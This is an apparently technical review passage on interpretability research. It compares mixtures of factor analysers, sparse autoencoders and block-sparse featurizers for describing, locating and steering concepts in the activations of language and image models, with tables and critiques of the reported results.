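N(x | μ, C) is the Gaussian density at x. The responsibilities sum to one and depend on each region's shape as well as its centre. Suppose two equally common regions lie in a plane. Region A has its centre at (0, 0), with variance 25 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region B has its centre at (7, 0), with variance 1 in both directions. The point (4, 0) is closer to B's centre, but A's responsibility for it is about 0.93, because the point is only 0.8 standard deviations from A's centre and 3 from B's.

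The model then estimates the hidden factors within a region:

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

This projects x − μₖ onto the region's subspace and shrinks the result to allow for noise. With one loading vector w and noise variance σ² in every coordinate, the shrinkage factor is ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + σ²). If ‖w‖² is nine times σ², the projection keeps 90% of its length.

The reconstruction is the sum over regions of Rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖẑₖ). In practice, one region usually gets nearly all the responsibility Rₖ(x), so the activation splits into that region's centre μₖ and a local offset Wₖẑₖ.

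The loadings depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, since rotating the axes within their subspace leaves the covariance unchanged. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the whole subspace as the meaningful object.

### How regions handle a curve

A region with one loading approximates a short stretch of a curve with a straight line, which takes far fewer vectors than covering it with single atoms. On a circle of radius one, K equal regions leave a worst-case error of (1 − cos(π/K))/2. Five regions keep the error below 0.1 and 16 keep it below 0.01. At two vectors per region, the mixture needs 10 and 32 vectors, compared with 32 and 315 atoms for an SAE that uses one atom at a time.

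The circle is still split across regions, and someone has to work out which ones belong together. A single region with two loadings would avoid this by spanning the whole plane. Several regions do help when a curve winds through many dimensions, because no single low-dimensional subspace contains it.

### Training and reconstruction

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on residual stream activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they trained one model with 1,000 regions, one with 8,000 and one with 32,000. Each region has a centre and ten loadings (rank 10), so the largest models contain 352,000 vectors.

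Each model was trained on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large public text collection. The starting centres came from K-means clustering of 4 million activations. Completely random starting centres often led to poor solutions. Gradient descent then adjusted the centres, loadings, noise and region probabilities together to make the training activations as probable as possible.

They tested reconstruction on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The table gives the mean squared error for published SAEs, for the MFAs, and for K-means with 32,000 centres, which replaces each activation with the nearest centre.

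| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1K regions | MFA, 8K | MFA, 32K | K-means, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA of the same size, so the local offsets remove roughly a quarter to a third of the error left by centres alone. SAEs reconstructed better than MFAs with two exceptions, although Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs are better in every setting. The largest MFA is slightly better at layer 18 of Gemma, and every MFA is far better at layer 8 of Llama. The Llama result looks wrong because the SAE's error there is more than three times that of K-means with only 1,000 centres, which suggests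 a mismatch between the SAE and its inputs, perhaps in scaling. On the other three layers, the MFAs come reasonably close to the SAEs while describing each activation with one region and ten coordinates.

An MFA can also fail on unfamiliar text. It assigns every activation to some region, even when none fits, so it poorly reconstructs kinds of activations that were rare in training.

### Broad and narrow regions

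Some regions are narrow and cover one token or pattern, such as the word "National" in different contexts. Others are broad and cover a theme, such as film genres. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a sample of regions as narrow or broad, using 25 typical texts from each. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions rose clearly with the number of regions. In Llama, most regions were broad even when there were 32,000. So Gemma's activations seem to cluster more by token and Llama's more by meaning, though Shafran and colleagues note that differences in architecture, such as normalization, may be partly responsible.

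The loadings often divide a region into recognizable subtopics. Moving an activation towards the centre of the film-genre region makes words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Within that region, one loading promotes words about fantasy and role-playing games, another television, and a third detective and spy stories. In the "National" region, one loading promotes words about sports leagues and another committees and commissions.

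They also classified loadings as semantic, if the texts at one extreme share a meaning, or syntactic, if they share a form. Loadings in broad regions were more often semantic, and those in narrow regions were more often syntactic. These proportions are uncertain because the human annotators often disagreed about loadings, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But three annotators agreed on whether each of the 29 regions they checked was broad or narrow.

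Neighbouring regions often cover related topics. In Llama, for example, one group of neighbours covers happiness, surprise and other emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the 8,000-region models and asked GPT-5-mini how many of each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of regions, at least two did for 36%, and all three did for 20%. The researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen regions, so some of the overlap could be chance matches between common themes.

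These results fit the idea that a curved or complex concept spreads over several flat patches. They also mean that an MFA, like an SAE, can split a concept into pieces. Regrouping the pieces should be easier with an MFA because the distance between centres gives a starting point, whereas SAE atoms that belong together may point in unrelated directions. But for 39% of regions, none of the three nearest neighbours shared the region's theme, so distance is an unreliable guide.

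Shafran and colleagues also report interpretability scores of 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs, but the scores come from different tests, so the gap is hard to interpret.

### Locating a variable

A good description of activations should also identify the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. Two tests from a public benchmark check this by changing that part and seeing whether the model's answer changes as expected. In RAVEL, the information is a city's continent, country or language, and in MCQA, it is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

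Shafran and colleagues used desiderata-based masking (DBM), a supervised method, to select the regions and loadings that carry each variable. The benchmark selects SAE atoms in the same way. It also includes three other methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the main directions of variation across all activations; DBM applied to the raw coordinates; and DAS, a strong supervised method that learns its own directions. The scores are percentages.

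| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
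| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats SAEs on all eight rows and beats DBM on five. It narrowly beats DAS on continents but trails it by more than 10 points on MCQA.

For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples instead of using the large ones trained on the Pile. They tried 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, so some of MFA's lead probably comes from its more relevant training data. The lead also varies by layer. At layer 8 of Gemma, for example, the SAE scored higher than the MFA on continents, 66.7 to 56.0.

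When Shafran and colleagues allowed MFA to use only the centres on Gemma, it kept its scores on RAVEL (86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country) but fell from 80% to 39% on MCQA. The facts about cities are therefore available from the region alone, while the position of the correct option depends on the local offset.

Dividing the space into regions apparently did not help on RAVEL, where a single factor analyzer, with one centre and one subspace for all activations, scored the same as the mixture. On MCQA the single factor analyzer reached only 35% in both models, and Shafran and colleagues conclude that complex variables require local models. The PCA scores weaken this argument, because PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, yet it nearly matched MFA on Gemma and beat it on Llama. The single factor analyzer had at most 50 dimensions, so it may have scored poorly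 because it had too few dimensions rather than because it lacked regions.

### Steering towards a centre

Steering with an SAE usually means adding a multiple of an atom to the activation. Shafran and colleagues instead move the activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

At α = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at α = 1 the centre replaces it. They reason that a centre is a location, not a direction. For finer control, they add a combination of loadings to the activation, x′ = x + Wv, where v sets how far to move along each loading.

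To compare methods, they steered Gemma and Llama while the models continued the phrase "I think that". They tried 250 random centres and 250 SAE atoms per layer, each at many strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it expressed the intended concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of these two ratings at the best strength.

On Gemma, MFA centres had roughly twice the median score of SAE atoms. On Llama, their median score was about a third higher on average, but they did less well at layer 8. In most settings they also beat difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between the average activations of texts with and without a concept. Using more regions brought no consistent gain.

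Prompting and ReFT-r1 did better than all of these. Prompting here meant telling the model in plain words which concept to discuss. ReFT-r1 learns a direction from labelled examples by training it through the language model. MFA matched both methods on Gemma for expressing the concept but was less fluent, scoring 0.84 to 0.87 for fluency at the early layer, compared with 0.97 for SAEs and 1.01 for prompting.

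The gap between MFA and SAEs also looks smaller in means than in medians. In a preliminary test on 100 atoms or centres at layer 18 of Gemma, the mean score was 0.24 for the largest MFA and 0.195 for the SAE, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Each method was also scored on its own concepts. A broad theme such as film genres may be easier to bring out than the specific pattern an SAE atom represents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the geometry.

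The preliminary test does support treating centres as locations. Adding multiples of a centre, as one would with an atom, cut the mean score from 0.24 to 0.124. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for concepts with many values, such as animals and countries. The study drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved activations towards them, and checked whether the output mentioned the concept and covered its full range. Across ten methods and four models, subspaces shifted away from the origin did better than single directions and unshifted subspaces, mostly because of the shift and much less because of the choice of directions. No method consistently beat prompting.

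The importance of the shift is not evidence for regions, because most of the shifted subspaces in that benchmark came from examples of one concept at a time, without dividing activation space. An independent test of whether the division itself improves steering would have to keep the shift and vary the number of regions.

### Ten dimensions in every region

An MFA with the same rank everywhere gives a set of local charts, which are flat maps of small pieces of the space, but it does not model strata of varying dimension. Shafran and colleagues use rank ten, so a region gets ten loadings whether it has three real directions of variation or forty. They chose ten as a compromise between capturing variation and keeping training manageable, and they attribute the remaining reconstruction gap to this limit.

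Their K-means results suggest that the limit matters. If data fill an m-dimensional piece evenly, the squared error of K-means with K centres falls in proportion to K^(−2/m). Going from 1,000 to 32,000 centres cut the error by 22% to 28% in the three layers where the figures are precise enough to calculate the reduction, which implies an m of roughly 21 to 28. Noise inflates these estimates, and they average over regions that may differ greatly, but they are at least twice the model's rank.

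A version with varying rank would first need a way to choose each region's rank. Trying every combination is infeasible, since 8,000 regions with 50 possible ranks each allow 50⁸⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Choosing ranks by likelihood alone wouldn't work either, because adding a loading to a region never lowers the maximum likelihood.

Ghahramani and Beal, in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, solved this for small problems by penalising extra loadings. Each loading has a prior distribution centred on zero, and the method infers the width of that prior from the data. If the data do not justify a loading, the width shrinks towards zero and the loading disappears. They tested the method on six artificial clusters in ten-dimensional space, with true dimensions of 7, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. With 300 points per cluster, it recovered the number of clusters and all six dimensions.

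The method was less accurate with little data, however. With 32 points per cluster, it estimated 6 dimensions for the seven-dimensional cluster and 3 for the four-dimensional one. With 16 points, it merged some clusters. A region of activation space could therefore look lower-dimensional than it is because few tokens land there. With 100 million activations and 32,000 regions, the average region gets about 3,000 activations, but some may get far fewer.

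Murphy, Viroli and Gormley (2017), in *Infinite Mixtures of Infinite Factor Analysers*, use a related method that allows unlimited loadings in each cluster but shrinks each successive one more strongly. They argue that forcing every cluster to have the same rank can make the clustering worse. Because the loadings approach zero without reaching it, they drop a loading when about 70% of its entries are within 0.1 of zero, and they describe this choice as delicate. Both methods were tested on much smaller problems than modeling a language model's activations, and Murphy and colleagues rely on repeated random sampling, which would be slow at that scale.

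A penalty that works with gradient descent would probably be more practical. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses one in an SAE with blocks of atoms. It penalizes the sum of the singular values of each block's matrix, which measure how much the block uses each of its main directions. The singular values of weak directions then drop to zero, so blocks can end up with different ranks. The same kind of penalty could apply to an MFA's loadings, although it would also shrink the strong directions, much as an L1 penalty shrinks activation strengths in an SAE.

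Another option is to estimate the local dimension first and set each region's rank to match. *Less is More* estimates local dimension for each token's activation, but the estimates depend on the number of neighbours and samples used. Rank and local dimension also differ when a region is curved. For example, a region that covers a whole circle has a local dimension of one but spans a plane, so it needs a rank of two.

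Differences in noise between regions would also need attention. Shafran and colleagues use the same noise variances in every region, so in a noisy region the loadings have to account for the extra noise, and the region would appear to have more dimensions than it does. Murphy and colleagues let each cluster have its own noise variances.

One could test for strata by increasing the number of regions. Smaller regions are flatter, so the ranks of their linear models should fall at first and then settle. If the ranks settled at clearly different values in different parts of the space, and did so again on fresh data, that would be good evidence for strata. If they settled at one common value, a single manifold would be enough to explain the result.

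Letting rank vary between regions would not change the assumption that each activation belongs to one region. If a token combines several independent features, a mixture needs a separate region for every combination that occurs. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes block-sparse featurizers, which avoid this by adding up contributions from several blocks.

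## Does an activation lie in one region or is it a sum of several parts?

A mixture and a sum are two hypotheses about how a network builds an activation. In a mixture, each activation comes from exactly one of several regions, whereas in a sum, several features are present at once and each adds its own vector. A mixture suits a word's identity, because a word can be "Monday" or "Tuesday" but never both. A sum suits properties that can occur together, such as being capitalised, part of a question and part of a legal contract. Networks may well use both, but a method built for one will describe the other incorrectly.

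### Two planes in four dimensions

Suppose feature A, when active, contributes a vector a in the plane of the first two coordinates, and feature B contributes a vector b in the plane of the last two. If the features never occur together, the activations lie on the two planes and the local dimension is two. If they occur together, the activations a + b fill all four dimensions.

Suppose we fit an MFA with one region per plane, both centred on the origin, and give it the activation a + b, where a = (1, 0, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 1, 0). Region A reconstructs a and region B reconstructs b. If one region gets all the responsibility, the output is either a or b, and half of the activation's squared length is lost. If each region gets half, the output is (a + b)/2, which has the right direction but half the length.

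*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) explains this failure geometrically, claiming that a weighted average of points from the separate subspaces, with weights that sum to one, can never reach the sum. The claim holds for bounded shapes but not for subspaces through the origin. If a lies in one plane and b in another, then 2a and 2b lie in those planes too, and their average is a + b. The set of all such averages, called the convex hull, is therefore the entire sum of the two planes. If a and b must instead lie on circles of radius one, averaging them with weights w and 1 − w gives parts of lengths w and 1 − w, while a + b has two parts of length one.

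The limit on MFA comes from how it chooses coordinates and weights. To reach a + b, region A would have to place its point at 2a, but its shrunken projection never goes past a. An even split of responsibility means the source is uncertain, as Fel and colleagues also point out, not that both features are present.

An even split is also rare. Suppose each region has variance 1 along its own plane and 0.01 in the other directions. If a is 10% longer than b, the odds favour region A by about 33,000 to one, so the MFA returns a and treats b as extremely unlikely noise.

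A region with four loadings would reconstruct a + b exactly, but it would return a single point in a four-dimensional space. Because the axes of that space are arbitrary, the point's coordinates wouldn't show which part was a and which was b. A mixture can therefore reconstruct activations well without separating the features.

### Why a sum of manifolds leads to blocks

Fel and colleagues start from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues proposed, and ask which kind of sparsity fits it. They add the assumption that every manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions. An activation is then

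x = Σ z_g D_g + ε, summed over the active blocks g

Here D_g is a block of b orthogonal directions, and z_g is a list of b coordinates within it. The last term, ε, is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate.

Fel and colleagues use a spike-and-slab prior to describe how the coordinates are distributed before the activation is observed. With probability 1 − π, all the coordinates of a block are zero (the spike). With probability π, they are uniformly distributed in a ball of radius R (the slab). If V is the volume of that ball, the density inside it is π/V.

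The aim is to find the most probable code z for a given activation x. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns this into a minimization with three kinds of cost:

- The noise costs ‖x − zD‖²/(2σ²), where D stacks all the blocks.
- Every inactive block costs −log(1 − π).
- Every active block costs −log(π/V), wherever its coordinates lie in the ball.

Activating a block therefore adds a fixed amount, log((1 − π)V/π). Multiplying everything by σ² and dropping constants leaves

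½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π)

Suppose a two-dimensional block is active on one in 32 activations, with R = 1 and σ = 0.1. Then λ is about 0.046, and a block orthogonal to the others should be activated if its coordinate vector is longer than √(2λ), or about 0.3. A shorter vector is more probably noise.

The form of this penalty is more reliable than its size. The derivation compares a probability for the spike with a density for the slab, so λ depends on the units used to measure activations and is negative in some of them. Fel and colleagues conclude that the threshold rises with the block dimension because V grows like Rᵇ, but with R = 1 the volume is 4.2 in three dimensions and only 0.24 in sixteen. In any units, the penalty depends on the number of blocks and not on how many coordinates vary inside them.

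The penalty depends on a block only through its norm ‖z_g‖, because rotating the block's directions, and its coordinates to match, leaves its contribution to x unchanged. A penalty that changed under this rotation would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The L1 penalty does. It is 1 for a point with coordinates (1, 0), but 1.41 for the same point if the axes are turned by 45 degrees. Two coordinate vectors can be rotated into each other exactly when they have the same norm, so a penalty that doesn't depend on the choice of axes can use only the norm. A different slab changes the details of the penalty. For example, a Gaussian slab adds a penalty on the squared norm of each active block.

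An MFA is the special case of the same calculation in which exactly one block is active, apart from the MFA's region centres. An ordinary SAE is the case where b is one.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the exact best set of blocks is infeasible for large dictionaries, so Fel and colleagues approximate it with three versions of the block-sparse featurizer (BSF). All three reconstruct the activation as zD.

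- The Vanilla BSF computes the coordinates with a freely learned linear encoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. It works like a TopK SAE applied to whole blocks.
- The Grassmannian BSF also keeps the k largest blocks, but the directions inside each one must stay at right angles. Its encoder is the decoder transposed and multiplied by one learned number, so it has no separate encoder weights.
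- The Group Lasso BSF has a free encoder and lets the number of active blocks vary. It multiplies each block's coordinates by 1 − θ/‖z_g‖, or by zero if that is negative, and the loss includes the sum of the block norms. With a threshold θ of 1, the coordinates (3, 4) have norm 5 and become (2.4, 3.2). The point moves towards the origin without changing direction.

None of them uses a ReLU, so coefficients can take either sign and each block can reach its whole subspace. A ReLU would restrict each block to a cone, as it does the atoms of an ordinary SAE. A block of two perpendicular directions could then reach only a quarter of its plane, and a block of three only an eighth of its space.

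### A test with known answers

To check whether training finds the right blocks, Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the features were line segments, and half were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres, tori and helices. Their subspaces have about 237 dimensions in total, more than the 128 available, so the features are in superposition. Each of the 300,000 training activations was the sum of exactly four features, without noise.

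For each true feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence. They then measured the share of variance in the feature's contribution that this block alone could reconstruct, which they call per-block R². For the SAE, they allowed as many atoms as the feature's subspace has dimensions.

They also tested MFA and SMixAE, a method Francel (2026) designed to find manifolds in language models. SMixAE first applies a linear map and a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. It then divides the result among many "experts", compresses each expert's share to a few coordinates, and keeps the experts with the largest norms across a batch.

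| Method | Per-block R² | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 | |

The SMixAE repair removed the leaky ReLU and selected experts separately for each activation. Fel and colleagues attribute the original problem partly to the cone restriction, although a leaky ReLU lets negative values through and SMixAE mixes them again before selecting experts. Without a score for each change, it is unclear how much either contributed. Selecting separately for each activation has an advantage in this test because every activation contains exactly four features.

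The MFA repair kept the subspaces MFA had learned and changed only how it used them. For each activation, it picked the few best-fitting subspaces and solved for all their coordinates together. Some runs also included a little further training. The jump from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that MFA can learn much of the right geometry from data that violate its assumption, and then lose it by averaging. Fel and colleagues describe the repair as a heuristic because the result no longer corresponds to a coherent probability model.

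The low SAE score shows only that a few atoms aren't enough to represent one feature, which is the splitting described earlier. The full code may still contain the feature.

The test also favours BSFs. Its data come from the additive model that block sparsity assumes, and the best Vanilla BSF in the sweep used four active blocks of four dimensions, enough for any single feature in the data. A good score shows that training can find such features when they exist, but it is not evidence that real networks have them.

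There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four features out of 128, far more than an MFA has regions, and the MFA's overall reconstruction of the artificial data levelled off near an R² of 0.47. Some evidence from real networks, however, fits the one-region view better. On language models, Shafran and colleagues' largest MFAs had errors within about 35% of those of published SAEs on the three layers where the comparison looks sound. If language-model activations were sums of many independent features of similar size, one region and ten coordinates should have done much worse. A likely explanation is that one component, perhaps the token's identity or its general topic, accounts for much of the variance and the rest is a sum of smaller parts. Combinations of features may also recur often enough for a region to cover each common one.

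### What blocks find in image models

Fel and colleagues trained most of their BSFs on DINOv3, an image model that learns from unlabelled pictures. They used the last layer's 768-dimensional activations for image patches and varied the block dimension from 1 to 32. Individual blocks correspond to recognizable things and the ways they vary. In one block, moving through the subspace changes the image from leafy cabbage to cauliflower.

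Two blocks responded to lighting. The researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a bunny and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them. Whatever the object, one block's norm followed the amount of light reaching it at every height of the sun, and another tracked the volume of shadow. This is good evidence that the blocks represent lighting, but only weak evidence that they need several dimensions, because the strength of a single direction could also follow brightness.

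Blocks also beat single atoms at every sparsity level when the test was to find the one unit that best detects each ImageNet category. Part of this lead comes from the procedure, which used labelled images to choose the best direction inside each block, whereas an SAE atom has only one direction. The maps of where blocks are active were smoother too. With 64 active units, the maps for four-dimensional blocks varied about five times less between neighbouring patches than the maps for atoms, as expected if a block stays active while a patch's position inside it changes. Blocks also gave shorter descriptions of the activations, a comparison that a later section examines.

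InceptionV1, an older image classifier, offers a check against earlier findings. Some of its neurons detect curves, with each neuron responding to a narrow range of orientations, and SAE atoms divide the orientations in the same way. A single 16-dimensional Grassmannian block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop, which Fel and colleagues broke down into simple waves:

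- 59% of the variance repeats once per full turn.
- 18% repeats every half turn.
- 12% repeats every third of a turn.

The second wave would explain why some families of curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. To rule out an artefact, the researchers fed the same block an input with only the first wave plus noise of matching size. The second and third waves then each accounted for about 0.04% of the variance.

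Orientation is one number, so the loop is one-dimensional, but it needs a subspace of at least six dimensions, two for each of the three main waves. Blocks are therefore better at keeping a curved feature together than at showing its local dimension, which has to be estimated from the shape of the points inside the block.

### How many dimensions does a block use?

On DINOv3, blocks use two to four dimensions on average, even when they have 16 available. These figures are stable ranks, meaning the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. The average stable rank levels off near three as the block dimension grows.

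Stable rank is low whenever one direction dominates, so it can greatly understate the number of directions in use. For example, if each wave in the curve block divides its variance evenly between the two dimensions of its plane, the strongest direction has 29.5% of the variance and the stable rank is about 3.4, although the three main waves need six dimensions. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker directions. By that measure, 16-dimensional Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks use about 10 dimensions, and Group Lasso blocks use fewer than three. The answer "two to four" therefore depends on both the measure and the architecture.

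*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) concludes from an average over 32,000 DINOv3 concepts that most concepts appear to be multidimensional. Besides the choice of measure, another reason to be careful about this conclusion is that the Vanilla and Grassmannian losses don't penalize the use of spare dimensions, so a block for a one-dimensional feature can use its other dimensions for whatever reduces the error.

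*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* shows, using artificial data with known features, that a block can use several more dimensions than the feature it matches. Ten-dimensional blocks that matched one-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.1, where effective rank is the number of directions that carry 90% of the block's squared weight. A penalty on rank lowered this only to 4.2. So a multidimensional block does not by itself establish that the feature is multidimensional.

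### Blocks in language models

These vision results may not carry over to text. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor match for language or video if applied directly, because structure there can be temporal or hierarchical. There is also an obvious reason for visual concepts to be low-dimensional manifolds, since pictures show objects that turn, move and change colour under varying light.

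The closest counterpart for language models is SASA, the method in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is almost a Vanilla BSF, and its main addition is the penalty on each block's singular values described earlier.

The paper proves a recovery result for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace. If the blocks are large enough, the penalty is not too strong, and only one block may be active at a time, then every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to one block, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof doesn't cover several features at once, where the encoder also has to select the right blocks.

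The main experiment used layer 7 of GPT-2. SASA had 4,096 blocks of six directions with 20 blocks active, which matches an SAE with 24,576 atoms and an L0 of 120. The comparison centres on absorption, where a general atom has unexplained gaps in its activity. For example, an atom for words that start with S might stay off for "snake" because a more specific atom already includes that information. The table shows average absorption for first letters and for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and colours. Prediction quality is 100% if replacing activations with reconstructions doesn't worsen the language model's predictions, and the description score measures how well a written explanation predicts when a unit is active.

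| Method | Prediction quality | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA has lower absorption, but it degrades the model's predictions more (1.3% against 0.3% to 0.4%), and its blocks are slightly harder to describe. The first-letter result also depends on the settings. At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had less absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%), and with 49,152 atoms and an L0 of 120, TopK had less (13.2% against 16.6%).

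SASA had the lowest family absorption in all nine combinations of dictionary size and L0, but that test compares a six-dimensional block with single atoms. A larger unit has more room to represent "some weekday" without gaps. Another test removes most of this advantage. It limits each method to six decoder vectors and uses a simple classifier to identify which member of the family is present, such as which weekday. SASA reached 86.2% accuracy and the best SAE 68.9%. With 24 vectors each, the gap was smaller, at 94.8% against 86.7%. Keeping related values together therefore seems to help most when a researcher wants to read a concept from a few numbers.

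The blocks also affect what the model does. In layer 8 of Mistral-7B, removing the subspace of the block that best detects month names from the activation of a month in the prompt lowered the probability that the model would repeat a month name from 86% to 41%. Removing the weekday block's subspace instead left it at 85%.

One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each category occupies its own part of the block's six dimensions. The block may represent a single concept of calendar time. It could also combine four features that rarely occur on the same token, since a block counts once toward sparsity whether it holds one feature or four. So a block-sparse model can represent an activation as a sum of blocks with a mixture inside each block, and finding features in the same block doesn't by itself show that they form a single concept.

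### Quadratic features

Bilinear autoencoders drop the flat pieces altogether. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, compute each feature from the activation x by multiplying two weighted sums:

f = (l · x)(r · x)

Here l and r are learned vectors. A single feature of this kind is large in a cone-shaped region and has the same value at x and −x. Sums of these features can describe other shapes, such as circles. If l and r are both unit vectors along the first axis, f is x₁², and a second feature along the other axis gives x₂². A circle around the origin is the set of points where the sum of these two features equals a positive constant.

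The autoencoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of the activation's coordinates instead of the coordinates. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, has 1,024-dimensional activations, so there are about a million products. Dooms and Gauderis rearrange the loss so that they don't have to compute each product separately.

A further layer mixes the features through a narrow bottleneck, and features that mix strongly are candidates for a shared manifold. Any combination of these features is still a quadratic formula, so the researchers can calculate from the weights alone which three-dimensional subspace matters most to that combination. They then plot activations in that subspace. They inspected about 50 candidates, and roughly half showed some nonlinear structure, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. They judged the shapes by eye and published the examples they found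 interesting, so the method is a promising way to search for manifolds, but the results don't measure how common manifolds are.

Quadratic features also make it harder to treat an activation as a sum. If x = a + b, the products of x's coordinates involve products within a, products within b, and cross terms that multiply a coordinate of a by one of b. In one dimension, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², where 2ab is the cross term. If a and b lie in perpendicular planes, a feature whose two vectors lie in a's plane still depends only on a. But reconstructing all the products also requires the cross terms, whose number grows with the square of the number of features present. Dooms and Gauderis's method is therefore better suited to finding shapes than to dividing an activation into additive parts.

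### Choosing a region, then adding features

A mixture and a sum can also be combined. A simple hybrid first picks a region c, then adds up a few features from a dictionary that belongs to that region:

x = μ_c + Σ z_g D_g^(c) + ε, summed over the active blocks g

The region could represent mutually exclusive facts, such as which token this is, while the sum represents everything that can occur together. If the blocks are one-dimensional, each region has its own SAE.

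Switch SAEs already have much of this structure. As Fel and colleagues describe them, a learned gate sends each activation to one of several smaller dictionaries, called experts, and only that expert reconstructs it. Switch SAEs were designed to train a much wider dictionary with the same amount of computation, and the regions are a by-product. A later variant activates several experts at once, so its reconstructions are closer to a sum of several parts.

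*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a small experiment that reconstructs activations by adding up contributions from several regions. The researchers divided GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and found the 16 main directions of variation in each. They then reconstructed each new activation from up to 16 of these local subspaces. This explained 84.0% of the variance, against 74.5% for the best 256 directions shared by all activations. Both methods use at most 256 dimensions per activation, but the local method should do better because it can choose different dimensions for each activation. A shared dictionary that could also choose its directions for each activation would be a harder baseline.

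Separate dictionaries duplicate features that occur in more than one region. If a feature such as "this text is in French" occurs in all 32 regions of a hybrid model, each region's dictionary needs its own copy, and nothing in the model marks the copies as the same feature. Fel and colleagues give this redundancy as the reason for activating several experts together. A dictionary shared by all regions avoids the copies, but it works only if "French" has the same direction in each region.

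## Which directions inside a multidimensional feature are fixed by the data?

A block-sparse featurizer represents a feature by a small subspace and a list of coordinates inside it. The data often determine the subspace without determining its axes. Another training run could return different axes that work equally well, so names given to individual coordinates may not carry over. The data fix the axes only if the points inside the subspace have the right distribution, or if the same directions also occur in other combinations.

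### Harmless and harmful ambiguities

The parts of a model are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, up to changes that don't matter. Reordering a dictionary's atoms along with their strengths leaves every reconstruction the same, as does doubling an atom and halving its strength. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists order, scale and a constant shift as unavoidable ambiguities in models of this kind, and none of them changes which directions the model has found.

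Rotation does change them. If a block has perpendicular directions D_g and coordinates z_g, then for any rotation Q

z_g D_g = (z_g Qᵀ)(Q D_g)

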